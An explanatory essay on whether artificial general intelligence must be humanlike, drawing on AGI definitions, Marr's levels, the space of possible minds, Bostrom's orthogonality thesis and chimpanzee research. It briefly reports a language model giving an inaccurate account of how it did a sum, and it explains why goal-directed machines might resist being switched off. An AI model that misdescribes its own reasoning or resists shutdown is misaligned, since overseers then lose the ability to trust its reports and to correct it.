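# Must artificial general intelligence be humanlike?

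## What does it mean to call an AI humanlike?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Narrow AI systems, by contrast, do only one kind of task. AlphaGo plays the board game Go and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, both at a level few or no people reach, but neither could draft a letter. Whether a machine with general intelligence would also have to think, feel or want as people do is an old question in the field. It matters in practice because people predict each other largely by assuming that others work as they do. How well this works with an AGI depends on how humanlike the AGI is. "Humanlike" can mean at least five things, and a machine may be humanlike in one sense but not the others.

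*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's work, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. There is still no agreed definition. Many of the proposed definitions come from the companies that build the systems, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites this as a reason to expect no agreement soon.

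Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine definitions of AGI and settled on two measures, generality and performance. Generality is the range of non-physical tasks a system can handle, including learning new skills. Performance is how well it handles them compared with skilled adults. On their scale, a "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who argue that generality comes in degrees and distinguish five of them.

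Most of these definitions compare AI with people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, explicitly define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They scored models on ten equally weighted abilities that psychologists test in people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools. To account for this variation, Burnell and colleagues would test a representative sample of adults with a secondary education and place the machine within the spread of their scores. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, holds that humans are not general intelligences,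 and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a human-centred definition leaves out every other sort of intelligence.

### Neural networks and language models

Most current AI systems are neural networks: programs of many simple connected units, in which training sets the strength of each connection. The idea goes back to 1943, when, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such cells could perform simple calculations. The networks of the 1980s, from which today's descend, kept that simplified cell and took little from the neuroscience of their own day, according to Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*

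A single unit does very little. It multiplies each number that comes in by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results together with a fixed offset, and passes the total through a simple function. With three inputs:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

A common choice for f turns any negative total into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, the weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.25, and the offset is −0.25. The total is 1 − 1 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the unit outputs 0.5. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the total falls to −0.5 and the unit outputs 0.

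Training changes the weights. If the right output in the first case was 1, raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the output from 0.5 to 0.7, which is closer, so the training program raises that weight slightly. It adjusts every weight in the network this way, repeatedly, across a vast number of examples. No programmer writes down how the finished network should solve its task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the models learn their own strategies during training, and that those strategies are inscrutable to the developers.

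A large language model is a large network that developers first train to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next word more probable. A second stage, post-training, usually turns this text predictor into an assistant with a particular character and way of answering. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's account of that year's international report, notes that developers now look to post-training for much of their progress.

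### Five respects of likeness

It is easy to slide from a machine that does what people do to a machine that thinks as people think. Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, describes AGI as a system that can tackle a wide range of tasks, then adds: "In other words, an AI that could think like a human." *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) pulls the two apart. Human-level intelligence thinks as well as people do; humanlike intelligence thinks in the manner people do; a machine may have either without the other. A test score can settle whether a machine is human-level. To call it humanlike, one has to add in what respect:

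- Behaviour: it says and does what a person would in the same situation, mistakes included.
- Representations: the patterns of activity by which it encodes things, words and ideas correspond to those in a human brain.
- Way of computing: it gets from question to answer by the steps a human mind would take.
- Motives and emotions: it wants, fears and enjoys the sorts of things people do.
- Physical make-up: it consists of parts like nerve cells, connected as they are in a brain.

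An AI can be humanlike in one way and not in others. In a Turing test, where judges hold text conversations and guess which partner is human, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real people. Its conversation was humanlike, though it has nothing like a human body. Momennejad (2022), in *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, gives examples of AI that behaves unlike people but matches or surpasses them in other ways. Chess programs beat every human player but don't choose moves in the sequences a human would. Some image-recognition networks predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and people fairly well, but mislabel a picture after a researcher adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Momennejad warns that researchers often assume progress on one kind of likeness will carry over to the others, when it may not.

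Motives need separate treatment because intelligence tests mostly don't measure them. Dietrich and colleagues complain that people often use "human intelligence" to cover much of human psychology, including drives and feelings as well as problem-solving, without noticing. They think it would be wrong to build a machine with a humanlike psychology out of curiosity, because it could suffer and would probably fear death. Burnell and colleagues similarly distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks, and they leave these tendencies out of the ten faculties they measure. A machine could therefore score highest on all ten while its motives remained unknown.

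### Marr's three levels

David Marr (1982), a British neuroscientist who studied vision, developed a way to distinguish such likenesses. He argued that one has to understand any information-processing machine at three levels. The top level is what the machine computes and why. The middle level is how it does so, which includes the representation it uses for its input and output and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, that turns one into the other. The bottom level is the physical device that carries out the steps.

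Marr's example was a supermarket cash register, which adds because of the rules of shopping. Buying nothing costs nothing, the total is the same whatever the order of the goods and whether the customer pays for them together or in two piles, and returning an item refunds its price. These rules are enough to establish that addition is the right operation, but they don't determine how the register performs it.

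To add 36 and 59, a pocket calculator of the sort Marr had in mind works directly in decimal digits. It adds 6 and 9 to get 15, puts down 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, and displays 95. A general-purpose computer first converts the numbers to binary, where 36 is 100100 and 59 is 111011. It adds these column by column, carrying only out of the leftmost column, and converts the result, 1011111, back to 95. The two machines use different procedures, but nobody could tell them apart from the outside. A child with pencil and paper may follow exactly the same procedure as the decimal calculator, but with a brain in place of transistors.

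Marr called the levels "coupled, but only loosely". They are coupled because hardware makes some methods more efficient than others. A brain, for example, has far more connections per nerve cell than a conventional computer has per logic gate, which suits it to doing many things at once. So likeness at one level is weak evidence of likeness at the next. Mistakes are more revealing than right answers, since different algorithms tend to fail in different ways at their limits. Marr and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first theory of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes after experiments on human perception counted against its algorithm, but they kept their account of what the brain was computing.

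Language models add by methods of their own. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the total and one to work out the last digit exactly, and combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing them. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve that circles as it climbs, and add by manipulating those helices, much as one adds hours on a clock face.

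The Claude result establishes that the model described its method wrongly, so humanlike talk about thinking is poor evidence of humanlike thinking. It does not establish that the method itself was unlike a human's, because the researchers compared it with the one children learn at school, and people doing sums in their heads may well estimate and work out the last digit too.

Four of the five respects fit Marr's scheme. Behaviour corresponds roughly to the top level, representations and way of computing to the middle level, and physical make-up to the bottom level. The fifth, motives, has no place in the scheme, because Marr's "why" is the purpose that makes addition suitable for a shop, not a motive of the cash register.

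### Four claims about AGI

Arguments about humanlike AI often conflate four claims: that AGI must be humanlike, that it probably will be, that it could be if engineers built it like a brain, and that nobody can know in advance how humanlike it will be. These claims cannot all be true of the same trait. If AGI must have human motives, for example, then people can know in advance that it will. But different claims can be true of different traits. A machine might have to represent objects roughly as people do without needing to fear death.

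Showing that AGI must be humanlike would require an argument that no system could do the full range of human intellectual work without the human feature in question, just as only addition satisfies the rules for totaling a shopping bill. A single AGI without that feature would refute the claim. Some scholars think such a machine already exists. Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current language models are general intelligences by reasonable standards. They also argued, according to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, that intelligence need not follow the human model.

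Whether AGI must be humanlike depends largely on definitions. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what it can do, and conclude that it need not think or understand in a human way. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected that whole approach. He argued that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. For Maudlin, calling something intelligent means judging that it produces its answers in a way appropriately similar to ours, so some similarity in how it computes is part of what "intelligence" means. If AGI is instead defined as a machine that passes human tests, then every AGI behaves like a person in the thin sense that it can do what people can do. Both conclusions follow from definitions rather than from evidence about machines,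 so the claim that AGI must be humanlike is worth testing only where the definition has not already settled it.

A single counterexample does not refute the claim that AGI *probably* will be humanlike. The relevant evidence is the trend across the systems people actually build. The claim gains support if networks with different designs resemble people more closely in some respect as they become more capable, and loses support if the resemblance levels off or shrinks. The huge range of possible minds counts against the claim only if engineers are likely to build minds from anywhere in that range.

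Human brains produce human minds, which supports the case for building an AGI like a brain, but it is unclear how much of the brain engineers would have to copy. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* calls reverse-engineering the brain the most natural strategy for anyone who wants a machine that can do any human task. That is a reason to expect such a machine to be capable, but not much evidence about its motives. By contrast, Galois' *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"* points out that early car engineers are unlikely to have obsessed over horse physiology, and links this to multiple realizability, the philosophical view that quite different physical systems can have the same mental states. If that view is right, silicon could support a human mind, and a general intelligence could also work without anything brainlike. The useful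 experiment is to add features of the brain to a network one at a time and measure whether its behaviour, representations or motives become more human. A negative result with today's networks would not settle the question, because their units omit most of what a living nerve cell does.

Dietrich and colleagues say that nobody knows how humanlike a thing must be to have general intelligence, least of all in its psychology. This is a weaker claim than that nobody can know. Still, even a finished model can be hard to predict. Anthropic's researchers expected to show that Claude did not plan ahead when writing rhyming couplets, but found that it picks candidate rhymes before it starts the second line. They guessed wrong about a finished model that they could inspect. A fair test of whether anyone can know in advance would have researchers write down, before training begins, how humanlike a system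 will be in a specific respect, and check afterwards. Repeated success would show that this can be known for that respect, while repeated failure would leave open whether a better theory could have predicted it.

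## Why might most possible minds be unlike ours?

The space of possible minds is the set of all minds that could exist, including those of humans, animals and machines. The computer scientist Aaron Sloman named the idea in a 1984 paper, "The structure of the space of possible minds". Writers on AI have since used it to argue that AGI need not be humanlike. If human minds fill only a small part of the space, a general intelligence could lie elsewhere in it and have little in common with a person.

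### A space with many divisions

Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds* that Sloman started from familiar differences, such as those between adults and infants, or between humans and chimpanzees, dogs and mice. Machines widen the range, since two identical computers can behave quite differently when they run different programs. Sloman concluded that no single line divides things with minds from things without them. He also held that the space of possible minds has many discontinuities and "not two but many extremes", rather than a smooth scale from simple to clever.

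A thermostat, one of Sloman's examples of a very simple system, shows what a discontinuity might be. A thermostat that reacts only to the present temperature cannot distinguish a warming room from a cooling one, but it can if it also stores the previous reading. This small change adds a new ability, and there is no halfway point between storing a reading and not storing one.

Sloman wanted researchers to classify minds by what they can and cannot do, and then explain which mechanisms give them those abilities. His later paper, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, added that they should study the requirements each sort of mind meets, which he called its niche. On this view, a machine could share some human abilities and lack others, so its difference from a person can't be measured on a single scale.

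Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, drew a much simpler map in 2016, with only two axes. He redraws it in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), with capacity for consciousness on the horizontal axis and human-likeness on the vertical. A brick sits at the bottom left. People belong at the top right, since human-likeness is measured against them and they are the surest case of consciousness. Bees, octopuses and cats lie in between, and a chimpanzee would presumably sit close to people. Shanahan puts language models in unexplored territory near the bottom edge of the occupied region. They use language much as people do, but unlike bees, they have no body and share no biological ancestry with us.

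The bottom right of the map, for things that are highly conscious but not at all humanlike, is empty. Shanahan (2024) calls it the "void of inscrutability" in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*. His reasoning, taken from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that words such as "conscious" get their meaning from what people can observe in a world they share. Suppose explorers find a featureless white cube on the Moon, and scientists work out that its heat patterns are a computation simulating a world with an agent in it. If the scientists can put an object into that world and control it, they can interact with the agent, much as a diver can with an octopus, and can sensibly ask whether it is conscious. If its behaviour stayed unintelligible whatever they tried, Shanahan thinks the word "conscious" would have no use, and the thing would belong beside the brick on the map however complex it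 was.

The void therefore follows from Shanahan's view of how language works, not from a survey showing that all conscious minds resemble people. Intelligence is not one of the map's axes, and Shanahan says that complexity would need a third. The map therefore leaves room for a machine that solves problems of every kind and is very unlike a human. In an earlier talk, *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) leaned towards the view that general intelligence does not require consciousness. He also suggested that features of consciousness that occur together in people could occur separately in a machine, which might be aware of its surroundings but have no emotions and be unable to suffer.

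An obvious weakness of the map is that it reduces human-likeness to one number, so a language model's place on it depends on how much conversation counts relative to physical make-up. Shanahan calls the diagram philosophically problematic and uses it only as a rhetorical aid.

### Why people are alike

Sloman and Shanahan describe the space without saying why people should crowd into one corner of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, offered a reason, and drew a conclusion about machines from it. The argument of Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, comes to this:

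1. All humans share one complex mental design, because they belong to one sexually reproducing species.
2. People predict each other by putting themselves in the other person's place, and this works because they share that design.
3. A machine mind need not share it.
4. So people should not expect human traits in a machine merely because it is intelligent.

The first premise rests on arithmetic that Yudkowsky (2006) had already set out in a draft. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently of the others, the chance that an individual has all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Even if nine-tenths of the population carried each gene, only about 35% would have the full set. A gene that helps only when the other nine are present gives almost no advantage while they are rare. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if each part becomes nearly universal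 before later parts depend on it. For example, one robin may have smoother feathers than another, but all robins have wings. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the brain, and cites research that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise.

For the second premise, Yudkowsky points to how hard it is to stop imagining other minds as human. In a 1996 experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, people who said that God could be in many places at once still retold stories as if God were in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories about a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. They made the same mistake, though less often. The experiment is evidence about human habits of thought, and it gives people a reason to distrust their first impression of a machine. It isn't evidence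 about what the machine is like, because the result would hold even if every future AI turned out to be humanlike.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Yudkowsky pictures a map on which all humans fit into a tiny circle, all living things fit into a slightly larger one, and minds in general fill the rest. He writes that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. People and petunias share much of their molecular machinery, which evolution has preserved for some two billion years. But chatbots, unlike petunias, can hold a conversation, so whether a person is closer to a petunia or a chatbot depends on whether one compares cells or behaviour.

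The conclusion means that we can't infer from a machine's intelligence alone that it will get bored, want respect, or fear death. More specific facts, such as how engineers built the machine or what they trained it on, could still support such an inference.

### Minds as programs

In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) tries to work out mathematically how large the space of possible minds is. If minds are wholly physical, a sufficiently accurate simulation of a mind is possible, and a simulation is a program. Every program is a string of zeros and ones, which can be read as a whole number. Each mind therefore corresponds to a whole number, though most whole numbers do not encode a mind.

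If a difference in a single piece of knowledge is enough to make a different mind, there are infinitely many possible minds. A mind whose favourite number is N can be copied and its favourite number changed to N + 1, and this step can be repeated forever. In principle, a computer could list all possible minds by going through the whole numbers and keeping those that encode minds. In practice, checking whether a number encodes a mind is hard, because by Rice's theorem no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on the check.

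About 100 billion humans have ever lived. Yampolskiy compares this number with the infinite number of possible minds and concludes that human minds are a small subset, with only trivial differences among them.

The proof is sound, but it does not show that most minds are alien. Applied to a simulated human who likes the number 7, it produces an endless series of simulated humans who differ only in their favourite number. (Larger numbers need more memory, but a program can have that.) So there are infinitely many humanlike programs too. "Most" has no fixed meaning when both groups are infinite, because the proportion depends on the order of counting. In the usual order, half the whole numbers are even. If they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, every whole number still appears exactly once, but only about a third of any long stretch is even. Anyone who says that most possible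 minds are unlike ours needs a way of counting them, such as by program length, and a reason to count that way.

A large number of possible programs can also all share a trait. Infinitely many programs can add, but they must all produce the same totals. Something similar could be true of general intelligence. If a machine cannot do most human intellectual work without, say, keeping track of objects it can no longer see, then every AGI will keep track of them, however many AGIs are possible. The number of possible programs is therefore a reason to expect AGIs to lack a human trait only if they can do the work without it.

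### Intelligence without human goals

Designers seem to have the most freedom in choosing a mind's motives. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the standard statement of this idea, which he calls the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, so knowing an agent's position on one axis tells us nothing about its position on the other.

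Bostrom thinks an AI's motives could be stranger than an alien's. An alien would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury and its offspring, while an AI need not care about any of these. One could imagine a very intelligent machine whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate ever more digits of pi.

Bostrom's argument relies heavily on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Such skill helps with any goal, so having it does not determine which goal an agent has. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is truly worth wanting, and would then want it. Bostrom replies that an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp such truths or be moved by them. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example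 of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could plan his life around this indifference with great skill, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

This reply also applies to AGI. Some intellectual work, such as writing a novel or calming an angry customer, requires understanding human motives. But it is possible to understand a motive without having it, just as a doctor can predict what a frightened patient will do without being frightened.

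Bostrom allows some exceptions to his thesis. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine whose main goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal might be very hard in practice. He thinks a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build in than humanlike values. That is plausible if a programmer writes the goal down, but less clearly so for a language model, whose tendencies come from training on text that people wrote.

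The same paper gives a reason to expect machines to behave in some ways that only look human. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the agent still exists, so a wide range of machines would have a reason to avoid being switched off. A machine that resisted shutdown to finish counting sand would act somewhat like a person who fears death. But it would not need to feel fear or value its survival for its own sake, and it might readily let itself be switched off if a copy could carry on counting.

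### Aircraft and birds

A familiar argument that general intelligence need not be humanlike compares birds with aeroplanes. Birds fly by flapping feathered wings. Aeroplanes have no feathers and don't flap, yet they fly faster and carry more, so flight does not require a bird's design.

In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes all animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space of minds. He calls language models "ghosts" to set them apart from animals. The blogger lnebres, in *speaking with ghosts*, quotes his suggestion that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. Karpathy thinks further training might bring the models closer to animals, or they might move further away and still be extremely useful.

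The comparison between birds and aeroplanes also gives a reason to expect some likeness between minds. Anything heavier than air that relies on the air to hold it up has to push air downwards, and both birds and aeroplanes do this with wings. Aeroplanes needed something to do the work of a wing but did not need feathers. People learned this by developing a theory of flight and building machines that worked. There is no comparable theory of intelligence. Fear of death seems optional, like feathers, since nobody has shown that any intellectual task needs it. A general intelligence may, however, need a way of representing objects, causes and other people's beliefs. Researchers can measure whether separately trained networks arrive at similar representations.

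### Engineers do not pick minds at random

Short versions of the argument often rest on an unstated assumption that AIs are picked at random from all possible minds. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, lists traits that all humans share, such as emotions, and says that one cannot expect them in "a random alien or AI". But engineers design AIs using particular methods, data and goals, which may repeatedly lead them to the same small region of possible minds.

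Readers of the forum LessWrong raised this objection in comments on MinibearRex's *The Design Space of Minds in General* (2012). One reader, stcredzero, asked about the AIs that tens of thousands of researchers could invent in the near future. That set is finite, though its members might be scattered over a large region. Another, wedrifid, discussed the worry that someone might build an AI that tortures simulated people. He argued that the likelihood of this has almost nothing to do with the share of mind space such AIs occupy, because people would build one deliberately or through a small mistake.

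A toy example shows how much the method of search can matter. Suppose that there are a million possible designs for a general intelligence and that 1 in 1,000 is humanlike in some respect. That makes 1,000 humanlike designs and 999,000 others. If engineers picked blindly, they would get a humanlike one 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that their methods are w times as likely to produce any given humanlike design as any given other design. With p for the share of designs that are humanlike, the chance of a humanlike result is

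wp / (wp + 1 − p)

| Bias towards humanlike designs (w) | Chance of a humanlike result |
|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

If 99.9% of possible designs are alien, but a search is 999 times as likely to end in any given humanlike design as in any given alien one (w = 999), half of all searches will end in a humanlike design. Deliberate activity often produces far larger biases. For example, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ ways to fill a line of twenty characters with letters and spaces, and nearly all of them are gibberish, yet people who try to type an English phrase almost always succeed.

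These numbers are invented, and w could also be below 1, which would make humanlike designs even rarer among the machines people build than in the whole space. The history of AI has examples of both. *Behaviourism's Revenge* observes that for most of that history the most impressive machines succeeded by being unlike people. IBM built its computer Deep Blue only to win at chess, and it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through more positions than any human could.

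Language models come from a different search. In an interview quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Karpathy says that developers train them "by imitation of humans", and not by anything like evolution. This pulls their output strongly towards what a person would write. It may do much less to make their motives humanlike, because the pressures that gave people their drives are missing. Karpathy contrasts the pressure to keep a tribe alive in the jungle with the pressures on a language model to solve the problem and get the upvote. So w can differ between traits of the same machine. The same training could have a large bias towards humanlike conversation and none towards a humanlike fear of injury.

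It also matters whether developers search independently. If ten companies each had a separate 50% chance of building a humanlike AGI, the chance that none would build one would be 1 in 1,024. If all ten used the same recipe, and the recipe determined whether the AGI was humanlike, the chance would be 1 in 2. AI companies use similar networks and data, so ten of their products are much weaker evidence about what kind of AGI is likely than ten independent attempts would be.

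Yudkowsky's chapter contains part of this objection. He notes that no one can predict in general whether an arbitrary program will multiply two numbers, yet engineers reliably make chips that multiply because they choose designs they understand. But people do not understand trained neural networks in this way. Training narrows the search, but engineers do not know exactly what it has found. Yudkowsky also warned that people might create AI by piling up working algorithms without deeply understanding the whole.

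The argument from the space of possible minds therefore counts against the claim that artificial general intelligence must be humanlike. We can't conclude that a human trait is necessary just because every known general intelligence has it, since until recently all the examples came from one species. Bostrom's thesis gives a good reason to doubt that anyone will find intellectual work that requires motives such as fear of death or desire for status. Whether such work requires some humanlike representations is an open question.

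The size of the space of possible minds has little bearing on what AGI *will* be like. To predict a machine's goals, Bostrom looks first at who will build it and what they want it to do, not at the size of that space. He also notes that a machine copied closely from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. Such an AGI would have human fears and attachments even if every other possible mind were alien.

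## What does the comparison with chimpanzees show?

Arguments about the space of possible minds mostly use imaginary examples. Chimpanzees have real, nonhuman minds that share much with ours, and researchers have studied them closely for about a century. Some writers on AI use this research to argue that a mind can have a great deal in common with ours without being human. Others use it to predict that our relation to AI will one day resemble chimpanzees' relation to us. The evidence supports the first claim fairly well but is a poor basis for the second.

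### Genes and brains

The popular claim that people share 98 or 99% of their DNA with chimpanzees comes from comparing the parts of the two genomes that clearly correspond, where about 1.2% of the letters differ. Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* reports that people share about 99.9% of their DNA with each other.

This method ignores any DNA that has no clear counterpart in the other species. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) reports the genomes of six ape species almost from end to end, including repetitive stretches that earlier projects had skipped. In comparisons among these apes and humans, between 12.5 and 27.3% of a genome did not align one-to-one with the other species' genome. For humans and chimpanzees, the figure is about 13%.

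Both figures are correct because they count different things. The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025) illustrates this with an invented stretch of 60 DNA letters. One letter differs between the species, and a single mutation inserted nine extra letters in the human version. That makes two differences in 60 (3.3%) if we count mutations, or ten (16.7%) if we count letters. Counting every inserted or missing letter also produces large differences within a species, 8.8% among chimpanzees and 13.8% among gorillas. Part of the difference between the two figures also arises because software struggles to align repetitive DNA. Why Evolution Is True's *Human and chimp genome comparison* (2025) stresses that chimpanzees and bonobos remain our closest living relatives on either count.

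None of these percentages measures how alike the minds are. Katie Pollard, a data scientist at the Gladstone Institutes, told Live Science that humans and chimpanzees are made of essentially the same proteins, used in somewhat different ways. Most of the differences are in DNA that does not code for proteins. Some of this DNA controls when and where genes are active, so a small change there can have large effects.

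The brains differ most obviously in size. An adult human brain weighs 1,300 to 1,400 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion nerve cells in the human brain, 16 billion of them in the cortex, the folded outer layer. Researchers who counted the nerve cells in one half of a chimpanzee's cortex found about 3.7 billion, which suggests between 7 and 8 billion for the whole cortex.

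Human and chimpanzee cortices have the same basic layers, with areas for sight, hearing and movement in corresponding places. Areas that combine information, rather than receive it directly from the senses, take up a larger share of the human cortex, but the difference can be modest. Chad Donahue and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, takes up about 1.2 times as large a share of the cortex in humans as in chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is therefore physically far more like a human's than any artificial neural network is.

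### Chimpanzees and two-year-olds

If people were simply apes with more brainpower, they should beat chimpanzees by a similar margin at every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose children that young because schooling, writing and mathematics had not yet shaped them, although they had been talking for about a year.

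Ten of the tasks were physical, such as tracking a reward as its hiding place moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, or picking a tool that would work. The other six were social. In one, the experimenter showed how to solve a problem and the participant could copy the solution. In others, the participant had to follow someone's gaze or work out what a person was trying and failing to do.

Children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical trials right, and orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children got 74%, while both ape species got between 33 and 36%. Children and chimpanzees had similar overall scores on the physical tasks but different strengths. Chimpanzees were better at following a reward that changed places, adding quantities and using a stick to reach something. Children were better at tracking a reward that had moved out of sight and judging causes before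 they acted.

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for learning from other people, which appear early and help children acquire other skills. They expect a child growing up outside any culture to develop few distinctively human abilities. MacLean (2016) separates two questions: how accumulated culture has changed human thinking, and how humans became so cultural. The experiment bears mainly on the second question, because the children had absorbed little of their culture but already learned from others far better than the apes did.

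The experimenter was always human, which favoured the children because the apes had to read the signals of another species. The apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The chimpanzees were older, at ten years on average, so their tie with toddlers on the physical tasks does not mean that adults of the two species are equally good at them.

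### Practice and the memory test

In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat adult humans at a memory task. Numerals appeared scattered across a touchscreen, then white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* describes a contest between three mother-infant pairs of chimpanzees and nine university students. When the numerals stayed visible for about two-thirds of a second, Ayumu and the students each got about 80% right. At 210 milliseconds, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed near 80%, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*.

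But Ayumu had practised the task over many sessions, and the students had not practised at all. Collins (2024), in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, describes two studies that corrected for this. Silberberg and Kearns found that people matched Ayumu after practice, and Cook and Wilson trained two students who did better than he had. Collins also cites a 2022 review that puts chimpanzee working memory, the amount a mind can keep ready for use at once, at about two items. That is roughly what a four- or five-year-old child can hold, and less than an adult can.

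Both follow-ups trained only a couple of people, but that is enough to refute the claim that no human could do what Ayumu did. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If a model has trained on thousands of examples of a puzzle and a person is seeing it for the first time, the difference in their scores may come from practice rather than the kind of mind each has.

### Beliefs and evidence

Philosophers have often treated changing one's mind for good reasons as a mark of human rationality. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda do it too. An experimenter hid food in one of two places and gave the chimpanzee a clue. The animal chose, received a clue that favoured the other place, and chose again. Seeing the food was a strong clue and hearing it rattle was a weak one. The chimpanzees changed their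 choice far more often when the weak clue came first than when the strong one did. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) reports that they made rational choices two or three times as often as irrational ones across five experiments with 15 to 23 chimpanzees each.

*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) describes a harder test, which removed the reason for a belief without giving any direct reason for the alternative. A chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it, so the animal had probably seen only the picture. Chimpanzees shown this screen switched locations more often than those shown a clear one, which left the original clue intact. A version with sound worked the same way, using either a stone, which could explain an earlier rattle,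 or a leaf, which could not.

Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that such behaviour is hard to explain without some notion of reflection. The simpler explanation that the animals consider one clue at a time and follow the latest good one fits poorly with the cases in which they stuck to a strong first clue. It also fits poorly with an experiment in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, where apes that received two equally strong but conflicting clues looked for more information, starting with the place they had originally favoured. In the same research, physical evidence influenced apes more than disagreement from a peer did, while the reverse was true of young children. This matches the pattern Herrmann and colleagues found. Hanna Schleihauf suggests that humans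 differ in giving each other reasons and asking for them.

It is less clear whether apes understand that someone else can be wrong. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed apes short films and tracked their eyes. In one film, a person in an ape costume hid in one of two haystacks while a man watched, then ran off while the man was away. The man came back and went to look for the person in the costume. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, a 2017 commentary, reports that 29 of about 40 apes looked at either location in time to be counted, and most of those looked first where the man wrongly expected to find what he was looking for.

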